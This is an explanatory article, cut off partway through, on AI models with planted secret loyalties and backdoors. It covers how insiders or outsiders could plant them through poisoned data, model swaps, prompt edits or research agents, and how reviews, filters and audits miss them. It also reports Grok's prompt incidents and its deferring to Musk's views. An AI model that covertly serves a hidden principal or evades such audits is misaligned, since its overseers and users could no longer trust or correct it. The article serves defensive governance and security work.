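# Guarding against hidden AI objectives by presuming rogue insiders rather than a hostile company

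## Who might plant a hidden objective in an AI system

A hidden objective is a goal that an AI model pursues without disclosing it to its users, operators or auditors. Large AI models learn their behaviour from training data rather than having it written out line by line by programmers, so someone with access to the training can add a goal of their own without leaving suspicious code for a colleague to spot. Researchers and policy analysts have proposed many safeguards against this, and which of them work depends on who planted the objective.

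Suppose an examiner finds that a widely used model gives more favourable advice whenever one businessman's interests are at stake. The overseer, perhaps a regulator or a government department that bought the model, asks the company how this happened. The company hands over its logs, which record who made each change to the training data, and the entries point to one engineer. If the company is honest, it can nearly settle the matter by dismissing the engineer, removing the bad data and retraining the model. But if the company's leaders ordered the tampering, they also decide who may read the logs and what goes into them, including whose name appears. The overseer therefore cannot tell the two situations apart by reading the logs more carefully.

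### Planted goals and accidental goals

Most of the discussion concerns backdoors and secret loyalties. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in a user's message. A secret loyalty is a deliberately planted, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or body, whom researchers call the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals.

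Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap, because a loyalty can stay dormant until a trigger appears. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish them by what the model can do. A model with a basic backdoor carries out a fixed act when it meets the trigger, while a model with what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty works out for itself how to help its principal, adapts to avoid detection and needs no trigger. The tampering may be technically identical in both cases. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence and situational awareness for the sophisticated version, but might acquire both in the near future. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train cruder, proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available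 models, and audits that only question the model fail to detect them.

Banerjee's October 2025 essay *Secretly Loyal AIs* excludes three similar cases from the definition. The first is a model whose preferences outsiders can see and check. For example, customers and regulators can object to an assistant that openly recommends its maker's products. The second is a model that obeys whoever is using it, and the third is a model that drops its safety restrictions when someone types a password. The password case is still a backdoor in the sense used here, because it has a trigger and a planted behaviour, but it has no principal.

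Models can also acquire undisclosed goals that nobody intended, because what a model learns from the rewards in training is not always what its developers meant to teach. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about who had made it, which may well be right. But the behaviour would look much the same if an employee or management had planted it, and an outsider has little evidence beyond the company's account and its records.

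The origin of a hidden goal matters because a person who plants one can study the safeguards and design around them, which a training process cannot do. That person also has a career and a reputation to lose, so the threat of punishment may deter the attempt. In the May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee adds that catching the person once helps a lot, because the company can then shut them out and retrain with much more confidence, whereas the conditions that produced an accidental goal may produce another in the next training run. He also expects planted loyalties to differ from company to company, since one principal is unlikely to infiltrate every leading developer.

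The principal, to whom a model is secretly loyal, may not be the one who planted the loyalty. For example, a foreign intelligence service might recruit an engineer to make a model loyal to its state. If a model favours its company's chief executive, the chief executive or an admirer on the staff may have planted that loyalty, or nobody may have. The same essay puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mostly senior officials in adversarial, US and allied governments and the heads of AI companies, and at 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that an auditor could test for loyalties name by name, though finding the principal wouldn't show who planted the loyalty.

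### Four kinds of culprit

The simplest case is one employee acting alone. Banerjee and Aarne list the likely motives as ideology, personal grievance or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. This employee already has authorized access to the company's systems and knows where monitoring is weak. The employee need not be senior. Junior researchers and engineers handle the training data and the model every day, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's would. The law provides some deterrence, but less than one might expect. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no one has yet tested that law against an employee who corrupts a model through access the company had granted.

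A few employees acting together are harder to stop than a lone employee, because one can make a change while another reviews and approves it. But each additional person involved might report the others.

Foreign agents belong in the same group as these employees, even though their orders come from outside. A recruited engineer and a hacker who has stolen an engineer's password both use an engineer's permissions, and they look alike to the company. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack in which Chinese operatives take over several engineers' accounts at once, so that one outside attacker appears to be several colleagues. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert access inside the leading AI companies by the time AI systems can do AI research on their own.

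Company leaders often have the authority to override the controls that bind everyone else. A leader who plants a hidden objective may still be acting against the company, in the sense that the board and most of the staff would be appalled to learn of it.

Finally, the organization as a whole may plant the objective. Its leaders would have to be involved, and the people who run the training, grant the approvals and keep the logs would have to take part or do as they are told, but not every employee would have to know. The company might want a model that secretly serves its commercial interests, or it might be acting for a government.

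Two working assumptions follow from this list. Under the insider assumption, the developer as an organization is honest, but one employee or a small group may not be. Under the hostile-company assumption, the organization itself, leaders included, may be planting the objective and deceiving its overseers. The lone employee, the small group and the foreign agent fit the insider assumption well, but the hostile organization does not. Leaders who act on their own fit neither assumption well, because they are a small group of insiders but the staff who operate the safeguards report to them.

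### How likely each culprit is

Nobody has measured how often people try to plant hidden objectives. The closest substitute is Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of states, insiders, terrorist groups and AI systems with their own goals.

The report rates states as the most likely attackers. They have the money, skilled staff and strategic motive, and they have carried out comparable operations before, for instance against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The main thing restraining them is the risk of getting caught, which would damage diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. The report rates insiders as moderately likely to attack, because legal penalties deter people, but an insider who tries has a good chance of success. Terrorist groups are also rated moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed because they have less money and skill. Criminals who want money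 rank low, since stealing a model or holding data to ransom pays better. The report gives no such rating for AI systems that tamper with their own successors, but it expects that models may become capable of this in the near future.

These ratings are judgements. Banerjee and Aarne give reasons for them but no probabilities, and do not define "moderately likely". The one real attack they describe is not evidence about insiders, because an outsider carried it out. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories from which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned.

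The categories also overlap, as the authors acknowledge. A state that recruits an engineer counts as both a state and an insider, so the ranking does not show how much of the danger would come through employees. But a foreign state would normally be attacking the company, whether it hacks in, recruits staff or plants text on the web. If foreign states are the most likely culprits, then the company is a victim in most cases, and the insider assumption is a reasonable starting point.

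There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this ranking. First, it does not show that a hostile company is unlikely, because Banerjee and Aarne classify disloyal executives as insiders and have no entry for a company that acts as a whole. Second, likelihood is only part of risk. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which considers the risk of a small group seizing power, Banerjee names company leaders alongside state actors as his greatest concern, because they have both access and good cover for using it.

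### Where someone could intervene

A developer builds a model in stages, and someone could try to plant a hidden objective at any of them. The access this requires and the evidence it leaves behind differ from stage to stage.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. An outsider can influence this stage without access to the company, as the DeepSeek case shows, but cannot know whether a given text will survive the company's filters, end up in the training set or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone could instil a sophisticated loyalty this way. An insider who knows the filters is better placed. The planted text remains as evidence if the company has kept its training data and recorded where and when it collected each piece. After an outside attack, that evidence may lead no further than a web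 page.

In post-training, the developer teaches the model how to behave, using smaller collections of examples and ratings. Most of this material is private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. But some of the data comes from public sources or user feedback, and companies also buy data from suppliers whose staff they do not vet themselves. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than web text, because they have worried more about outsiders than insiders. The planted examples stay in the dataset as evidence, and if the company logs changes, the log shows which account added them. Because the examples may look harmless, a record of who added each entry can be more useful than a reviewer's judgment of its contents.

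Someone might replace the approved model instead of corrupting it. In this attack, called a model swap, the substitute has not gone through the company's checks. The attacker needs write access to the company's model storage or to the system that puts models into service, or enough influence over colleagues to get the substitute adopted. A checksum, or hash, is a short code computed from a model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The company can detect a swap by comparing the checksum of the model in service with that of the model it approved, provided that someone makes the comparison and the reference code is genuine. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, says that the leading companies probably do not yet reliably prevent swaps. If so, a swap is probably the easiest of these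 openings, since no audit will have examined the substitute. The note's assessment is an outsider's guess from January 2026, and the companies' practice may have been better or may have improved since.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Someone can change it without training the model, and needs only permission to edit one file, or a few files where products have different prompts. It is also the most exposed place to hide anything, because every colleague who can open the file can read a plain instruction to favour someone, and users sometimes get models to reveal their prompts. Banerjee therefore considers such an instruction implausible. He recommends that designated owners approve every edit, and that safety testing teams can read both the prompt and the record of edits.

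The newest way to plant a hidden objective is through an AI research agent, a model that the company uses to write code, prepare data and run experiments. An employee who is allowed to give the agent orders could tell it to do the tampering. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that this will be the usual route, arguing that planting a sophisticated loyalty is too hard for a single researcher without such help. The employee would have to tell the agent what to do in ordinary language and in enough detail for it to act, and Banerjee argues that a company could watch for that message even if it could no longer follow everything the agent did afterwards. This is a forecast about attackers nobody has yet observed, and the monitoring depends on the company recording every such conversation, including those of its most senior people.

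### Why the insider assumption is attractive, and where it breaks

The case for the insider assumption starts from the fact that all these openings require someone to act. To plant a goal, someone must add data, replace a file, edit a prompt or type an instruction, whereas an accidental goal arises in training without anyone entering it. Each of these acts passes through an interface that the defender runs, meaning a system with its own permissions and records. The defender can therefore require extra permission before the change takes effect, which may stop it, or check the records afterwards to find who made it.

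Safeguards against rogue insiders do not have to work every time. An employee may decide against tampering if they think they are fairly likely to be caught, and then likely to be fired or prosecuted. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets this kind of deterrence as the goal, rather than making tampering impossible.

Some experimental evidence supports the value of such traces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to uncover it. The auditors succeeded only when they had access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and its training data. A team that could only question the model failed. This is a single exercise, but it fits the argument that auditors can often find a planted goal through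 the material someone used to plant it.

Even at an honest company, the argument has weaknesses. The company controls its filters but not the public web, so it encounters a poisoned web page only after the attacker has finished making it. It may also have let too many people edit the data without logging who did. Banerjee, who is generally optimistic about defending against secret loyalties, writes that he is not confident the leading companies have the necessary monitoring and logging in place. Money and engineering can reduce these weaknesses.

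A deeper difficulty is that the argument requires an intruder on one side of the interface and a defender on the other, and the two are only partly separate when company leaders are the culprits. A chief executive who wants the training data changed must either do it personally or ask someone, and an honest engineer may refuse or keep a copy of the request. But if the executive can also suspend logging or choose who investigates, evidence survives only if someone outside the executive's authority holds it.

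When the whole organization is the culprit, the separation is gone. There is no intrusion to block, because authorized people propose and approve the change with valid permissions. The company might keep accurate logs but withhold the relevant pages, or its staff might write false entries from the start. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later alterations or deletions, but not an entry that was false when someone wrote it. The successful auditors in the auditing exercise could search the model's training data, whereas an overseer facing a hostile company would have only the data the company chose to hand over, with no easy way of knowing what was missing.

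To use the same argument against a company, an overseer would need its own interface, a point that the company has to pass through but does not run. Building one is expensive and intrusive. One proposal from January 2026, the AI Assurance Levels, grades outside audits partly by how well they would withstand deception by the company. The overseer in the opening example has no such interface, only logs from the company and an engineer's name.

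## Requiring several people to approve each change

An employee acting alone can plant a hidden objective only if the company lets one person change the training data, the model or the system prompt without anyone else's approval. Multi-party authorization prevents this with a software-enforced rule that a sensitive change takes effect only after two or more people approve it.

The idea is much older than AI. Accountants call it separation of duties. The clerk who requests a payment may not also approve it or keep the books, so an embezzler needs an accomplice. Armed forces apply a stricter version, the two-person rule, to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centres for American Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time,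 and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. *Frontier Model Security*, a policy post from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, lists similar rules for bank vaults, food production, medicine and finance. It argues that AI companies should apply such rules to every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy their most advanced models.

The nuclear rule also has a limit that carries over to AI companies. Two-person control can stop a rogue officer, but it was not meant to stop a rogue commander. The president can order a launch alone, and both officers in the launch centre are then supposed to turn their keys because the order is valid.

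### One dataset, from request to release

Suppose an engineer has put together 40,000 example conversations to teach a model to answer tax questions better. Under multi-party authorization, the engineer must file a request before adding them to the training set. In it, the engineer explains what the data is for, where it came from and which model will be trained on it. The software computes a hash of the data file and attaches it to the request.

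A reviewer then checks the sources stated in the request, runs the company's filters and reads a sample of the conversations. The engineer should not choose or manage the reviewer.

If the reviewer is satisfied, they sign the hash with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. This means the reviewer has approved only this exact file. If the engineer slips in twenty more conversations the next day, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

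The training system checks for valid signatures from two different people, the engineer and the reviewer, and won't load the file without them, so multi-party authorization doesn't depend on staff choosing to follow a policy. The same rule has to cover the software that does the checking, or an administrator could switch the check off. Banerjee and Aarne want it to cover updates to the data filters too, since an attacker who can weaken a filter doesn't need to disguise data to get it through. In Anthropic's description of the pattern, nobody has permanent access to the critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time.

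Emergencies need an exception. If the model starts giving dangerous advice at three in the morning, the engineer on call can't wait for a colleague to wake up. Companies usually let one person act alone, alert others immediately and have someone review the action afterwards. An attacker would want to use the same exception, so a sensible company would limit it to a few actions, such as taking the model offline or restoring an earlier approved version, and would not let anyone use it to add training data.

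After training, the model needs a separate approval. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize its release and that someone independent verify that the model in service is the one they authorized. The log should record who approved the release, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. Banerjee has separately suggested that the approvers come from teams with different concerns, such as alignment, security and product.

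His best guess is that the easiest way for someone with a secretly loyal model to get around these safeguards is to persuade colleagues to adopt it, by combining the loyalty with a real improvement in what the model can do. The approvers would then want to sign because the model would beat the current one on every test they care about.

Some weeks after the approvals, someone who took no part in them should recheck a sample. This review can find patterns that can't be seen in any single request, such as two employees who always approve each other's work, or a reviewer who approves large datasets within a minute.

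### What each extra signature buys

To estimate how much protection to expect, suppose for illustration that 200 people have write access to the training data and that each has a 0.1% chance of being malicious.

If the 200 are independent of one another, the chance that none of them is malicious is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 81.9%, so the chance that at least one is malicious is about 18%. The chance that exactly one is malicious is 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 16.4%, which leaves about 1.75% for two or more. The same method gives about 0.11% for three or more.

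There might also be an executive who can tell the approvers what to sign, with, say, a 1% chance of being malicious. The combined figure would then be the chance that the staff include enough malicious people, the executive is malicious, or both.

| People who must act together | Chance that the 200 include that many malicious people | Combined chance, with the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 19.0% |
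| 2 | 1.75% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 1.0% |

Requiring a second person to approve each change cuts the combined chance from 19.0% to 2.7%. A third person cuts it by another 1.6 percentage points, and a fourth by only about 0.1. The chance cannot fall below 1% however many people must approve, because a malicious executive can direct all of them. Lowering it further would require approval from someone the executive can't direct, which in practice probably means someone outside the company.

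The company can also give fewer people write access. With 20 people instead of 200, the chance of two or more malicious employees falls from 1.75% to about 0.02%. This may take less work than requiring more signatures, since most of the other 180 people would never have to approve anything. Restricting access doesn't change the 1% risk from the executive either.

### Where the arithmetic is too kind

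The table is too pessimistic in counting any two malicious employees as a successful conspiracy, since they may want different things or never find out about each other. Most of its other assumptions are too optimistic.

The calculation treats each person's malice as independent of everyone else's, but an employee with a grievance may recruit a friend, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer has good reason to look for another. A foreign service may also take over several accounts and approve its own change. If there is a 1% chance of that, the combined chance with two signatures required rises from 2.7% to 3.7%. A third signature might do little to reduce the extra risk, since an attacker with two accounts can probably get a third. The executive isn't independent of the staff either, because executives influence who gets hired and promoted into the approving roles.

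The table also assumes that an honest reviewer always notices a malicious change. Suppose an honest reviewer misses 30% of them. When exactly one employee is malicious, that employee then succeeds 30% of the time, which adds 4.9 percentage points to the overall risk. The chance of an attack by staff under a two-person rule goes from 1.75% to about 6.7%, almost four times as much. That figure allows for only one attempt, and the chance rises with each try if the employee can withdraw a rejected request and submit it to another reviewer.

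The 30% figure may be too harsh for a short code change, but a dataset is harder to review. Reading 40,000 conversations at ten seconds each would take 111 hours, so a reviewer will read only a sample. If 100 of the conversations are poisoned and the reviewer reads 200 at random, the chance of seeing even one is about 39%, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a poisoning technique, Phantom Transfer, that got poisoned examples past an AI filter even when researchers had given the filter an exact description of the attack, and a tired human reader is unlikely to do better.

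A reviewer's signature is weak evidence that the data is clean. But requiring one helps deter malicious employees if the company investigates suspicious approvals, because the reviewer is a named witness.

### Two unauthorized changes at xAI

Twice in 2025, xAI blamed an individual employee for a change to Grok's system prompt. These are among the few public examples of an AI company explaining how one person got an unwanted instruction into a widely used product, though neither case involved tampering with training.

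In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that claimed Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. In another reply, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he wished the employee had talked to him or asked for confirmation first.

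That reply suggests that seeking confirmation was a courtesy and that the software did not require it. Babuschkin still thought the system had worked as it should, because xAI left its prompts open and users had caught the problem. He has a point about openness, but users caught the problem only after the change had gone live.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, which the company said the person circumvented.

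xAI promised three things: to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The second promise amounts to an admission. If employees could change the prompt without review until then, the company had a review policy but not multi-party authorization in the sense used here, at least for whatever route this person took.

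Outsiders could check very little of this account. xAI named nobody and gave no technical details, so they could not tell whether the person had acted alone, or whether the person had exploited a gap in the software, used an administrator's powers or borrowed a colleague's account. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with its answers for political reasons, and VentureBeat reports that Musk had himself promoted similar claims about South Africa. This is not evidence that he was involved in the change, but xAI could have issued the same statement whether it was honestly reporting a rogue employee or covering for its leadership.

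The published prompts were the one measure that outsiders could inspect, and xAI did set up a public page for them. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt, but the software developer Simon Willison did not find that passage in the published history. He concluded in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's manual process for updating the page was inadequate and that the page should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service. Without automatic updates, users can't confirm that Grok is running on the prompts xAI posts. There is no public evidence of whether xAI introduced the checks on employees that it promised.

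### What developers promise and what they report

Developers of the most advanced models publish frameworks for how they intend to manage severe risks. Most of the security commitments in these frameworks arose from concern about theft and only partly address hidden objectives.

The common reference point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, which defines five security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs and level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 adds the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 out of reach at the time. Its recommendations include keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing how many people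 can access the weights, and running an insider threat programme.

These measures help against a model swap but do less against data poisoning, because an engineer who prepares training data can corrupt the model without touching its weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that no equivalent set of levels exists for protecting models from tampering.

Anthropic has published the most on insiders. In May 2025, it reported that the security measures it had adopted for its more capable models included two-party authorization and formal change management. Their stated purpose was to protect the weights from non-state attackers. The safety policy then in force also did not require these measures to stop "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. These employees are among those best placed to carry out a model swap.

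Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, now works alongside a separate document of dated goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which addresses hidden objectives fairly directly. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. One reason it gives is to ensure that neither insiders nor attackers have manipulated the training. By July 2027, it aims to have made most of a list of security improvements that would make it harder to compromise its weights or training.

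These are goals, and Anthropic says it may change them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company promises to make a good argument for its decisions but decides for itself what counts as one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but says the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

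The only evidence of implementation comes from Anthropic itself. *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company built a prototype which checks that outputs come from a specific set of model weights. While doing so, it began signing all internal traffic that carries its models' output, which has caught one harmless fault. The page also reports that Anthropic started checking a representative sample of its post-training data against the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That could mean the existing reviews are good, or that neither method finds well-hidden tampering, and the report doesn't include enough information to tell which. Planting bad examples to see whether reviewers catch them would be more informative.

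The public roadmap is also redacted, but all full-time employees, the board and the trust that oversees the company receive the complete version. This lets honest staff notice if the company falls short of its plans, though it also shows the plans to any dishonest staff.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks, which focus more on dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, than on whom a model might secretly serve. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties its recommended protections to the RAND levels. Under OpenAI's framework of the same year, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's arrangements at that time were similar. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of the three companies, lists the chief executive, the responsible scaling officer and the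 board as the people who sign off on Anthropic's capability reports.

Senior people can reasonably be held accountable for releasing a powerful model, but their signatures don't reduce the 1% in the table, because the executive in that example is one of the signers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, has a related gap. It counts the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, so a malicious change that the company's leaders had authorized might not qualify.

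### What the approvals cost

Ordinary software engineering gives some idea of how much staff time this takes. A 2018 case study of code review at Google, by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues, found that the median change completed review in under four hours, and that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing other people's work. At that rate, 200 people would spend 640 hours a week on review, equivalent to about 16 full-time jobs.

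An AI company that reviews its code already does most of this work. The extra work is in reviewing datasets, filters and models too, and the Google figures probably understate it. Google's tools were mature and most of the changes were small, whereas a dataset can take days to read properly. AI agents also now write much of the code at these companies, which gives reviewers more to read. When reviewers fall behind, either research is delayed or they start approving changes without reading them.

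Banerjee judged in 2025 that security measures of this sort need little new research. He thought the bottleneck was implementation, which he called a medium-hard engineering problem with a non-negligible loss of productivity. In their later report, Banerjee and Aarne write that the measures cause enough friction to keep the industry from adopting many of them, and call for research into versions that developers would find easy to use. Neither work includes an estimate of the lost productivity. Anthropic has been running workloads in prototype high-security environments partly to find out how much productivity it would lose, but its October 2026 update doesn't include a result.

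Researchers train many experimental models that nobody outside their team will ever use, and requiring two signatures for each would slow the work for little benefit. A company could instead require approval only when data enters the training of a model it plans to release or use widely in-house, and again when that model is deployed. The drawback is that reviewers would then see months of work at once, close to a launch date, with colleagues waiting for them to sign.

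## Recording what goes into a model and testing what comes out

Two signatures on the tax dataset show that two people approved that exact file, but not which models were later trained on it or whether someone also trained on a second file that nobody approved. To find out, a company needs provenance, a record of where each piece of training data and each model version came from and who added or changed it. The company can then test the finished model and search the record for the cause of any odd behavior.

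### From a data file to the model in service

The record begins when data arrives. The company's software computes a hash of each file, and the person adding the file signs the hash together with facts about the file's origin. For public text, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and the time of collection. For AI-written text, they recommend recording which model wrote it, because a compromised model could pass its loyalty to a successor through the data it writes. Each later step that filters, rewrites or merges files gets its own entry.

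The software then chains the entries together by including in each new entry the hash of the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry. The table below uses a toy version with three-digit fingerprints. Each chain value is the last three digits of the previous value times 7 plus the new file's fingerprint. The chain starts at 0, so the first value is just the first file's fingerprint, 412. The second comes from 412 × 7 + 85 = 2,969, which leaves 969.

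| File | Its fingerprint | Chain value | Chain value if someone alters file 2 | Chain value if someone deletes file 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 085 | 969 | 525 | none |
| 3 | 730 | 513 | 405 | 614 |
| 4 | 268 | 859 | 103 | 566 |

The alteration changes file 2's fingerprint from 085 to 641. Files 3 and 4 stay the same, but the final value is now 103 instead of 859. Deleting file 2 also changes the final value. With only a thousand possible fingerprints, a cheater could quickly find a substitute file that matches. SHA-256, a widely used real hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for that kind of search to be practical.

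An administrator could alter file 2, recompute every later value and present 103 as the correct result. The change can be detected only if someone else has kept the original value, 859. The company has to store the chain values where the people who edit data can't change them, such as on write-once drives, and rehash the files from time to time. Keeping a copy outside the company would also make it harder for the administrator's bosses to rewrite the log.

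Next, the company links the data to the model by recording an entry for each checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The entry lists the hashes of the previous checkpoint, the datasets used since then, the training code and the settings. Anyone investigating the finished model can follow these links back to the tax dataset and the names of the engineer and the reviewer. If someone discovers a year later that the tax data was bad, they can follow the same links forward to every model trained on it.

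If an engineer can feed a file to the training system without the system recording it, every hash in the chain will still match, and the chain won't reveal the omission. The software that loads the data therefore has to write the entries itself, and the company has to close every other route into training. Repeating the training run to check the record usually doesn't work, because the same data and code can produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that others can reproduce exactly. An outsider who distrusts the company would need proof that the listed data produced the weights, which is harder still.

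Finally, the company compares the hash of the weights in service with the hash of the approved checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne would have the company repeat this check periodically, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. Companies often compress a model before putting it into service, which legitimately changes its hash, so the conversion needs a signed entry as well. Anthropic's prototype instead checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could also catch someone who alters the weights after the file has passed its check.

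### Standards borrowed from software

Google (2023) proposed protecting machine-learning models with two existing tools for software developers, SLSA and Sigstore. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded set of requirements for recording how a program was made and from what. Sigstore lets developers sign files under an identity such as a work account, and records the signatures in a public log.

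Signing a finished model is the most mature part of this process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model with one command and checks it with another. The check fails if the files have changed or the signer isn't the person or organization the user expected. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says the purpose is to confirm that a model is exactly what its creators intended. This is a slight overstatement, because the signature confirms only that the model is the one they signed. If they unknowingly signed a poisoned model, the check will still pass.

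The link from a model back to its training data is less developed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. It was then still working with another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, on adding training-data sources to the format (OpenSSF, 2025). SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk, extends the same signing method to datasets. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a system for detecting tampering with photographs and video to cover datasets and models.

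An Internet-Draft by Sharif describes the most complete scheme, which covers the training data, the full and compressed weights, the deployed model and each output. The draft is an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard.

These standards mainly address the handover of a model from its makers to its users. OpenSSF points out that one team generally trains a model and another deploys it, and that nothing about a model on a public hub shows whether it matches what its makers trained. Inside a single AI company, the same signatures would help guard against someone swapping the model, but would do little about an employee who adds bad data before anyone signs.

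### Plans A, B and C

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes three situations a company might be in, depending on how much of this it has in place.

| | Prevents model and prompt swaps | Audits the trained model | Tracks all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

In January 2026, Davidson suspected that the leading companies were in Plan C. He calls Plan C purely a problem of information security because better auditing can't prevent model swaps.

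In Plan B, the culprit has to hide the loyalty from auditors, who don't know everything the model was trained on. Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate eventually and would accept it only temporarily, while a company builds Plan A. In Plan A, the company can filter out bad data before training, or keep all the data and search it when an audit finds something strange.

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time a planted loyalty could be catastrophic, because AI systems will have sped up the engineering. That assumes companies will choose to use the extra capacity to keep records. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he thinks Plan B is most likely. He would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

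More recent evidence suggests that Anthropic is somewhere between Plan C and Plan B. Its prototype for checking outputs already runs on real traffic, but can't yet be relied on for prevention. The central records it aims to have by January 2027 could bring it closer to Plan A if they include all the training data. The public version of the goal refers to "critical AI development activities" without specifying whether that means every dataset. Davidson's suspicion may be out of date for other companies too, but they have published less to check it against.

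### What auditors find with and without the data

The case for Plan A depends partly on the idea that auditors do better when they can search the training data. The best-known support for this is the auditing exercise described earlier that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025.

However, the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the unsuccessful team had neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data contributed. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover hidden objectives, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Access to the weights therefore probably explains some of the teams' success. The exercise is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access, but weaker evidence for data tracking in particular.

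Lamerton and Roger's own experiment shows how badly an audit can go without either. They tested three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with a planted loyalty to one politician. In about 70% of test conversations with users whose extreme views would help that politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. It behaved normally in almost all other conversations, including those about other politicians.

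The auditors could only exchange text with the models. They used five methods:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue
- writing the start of what looked like its private notes
- having it continue raw text outside the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

The researchers also tested five levels of auditor knowledge. At the first, the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, they also knew that these can include secret loyalties. At the third, they were also told when the loyalty appeared, but not whom it served. At the fourth, they knew the politician it served but not when it appeared, and at the fifth, they knew both.

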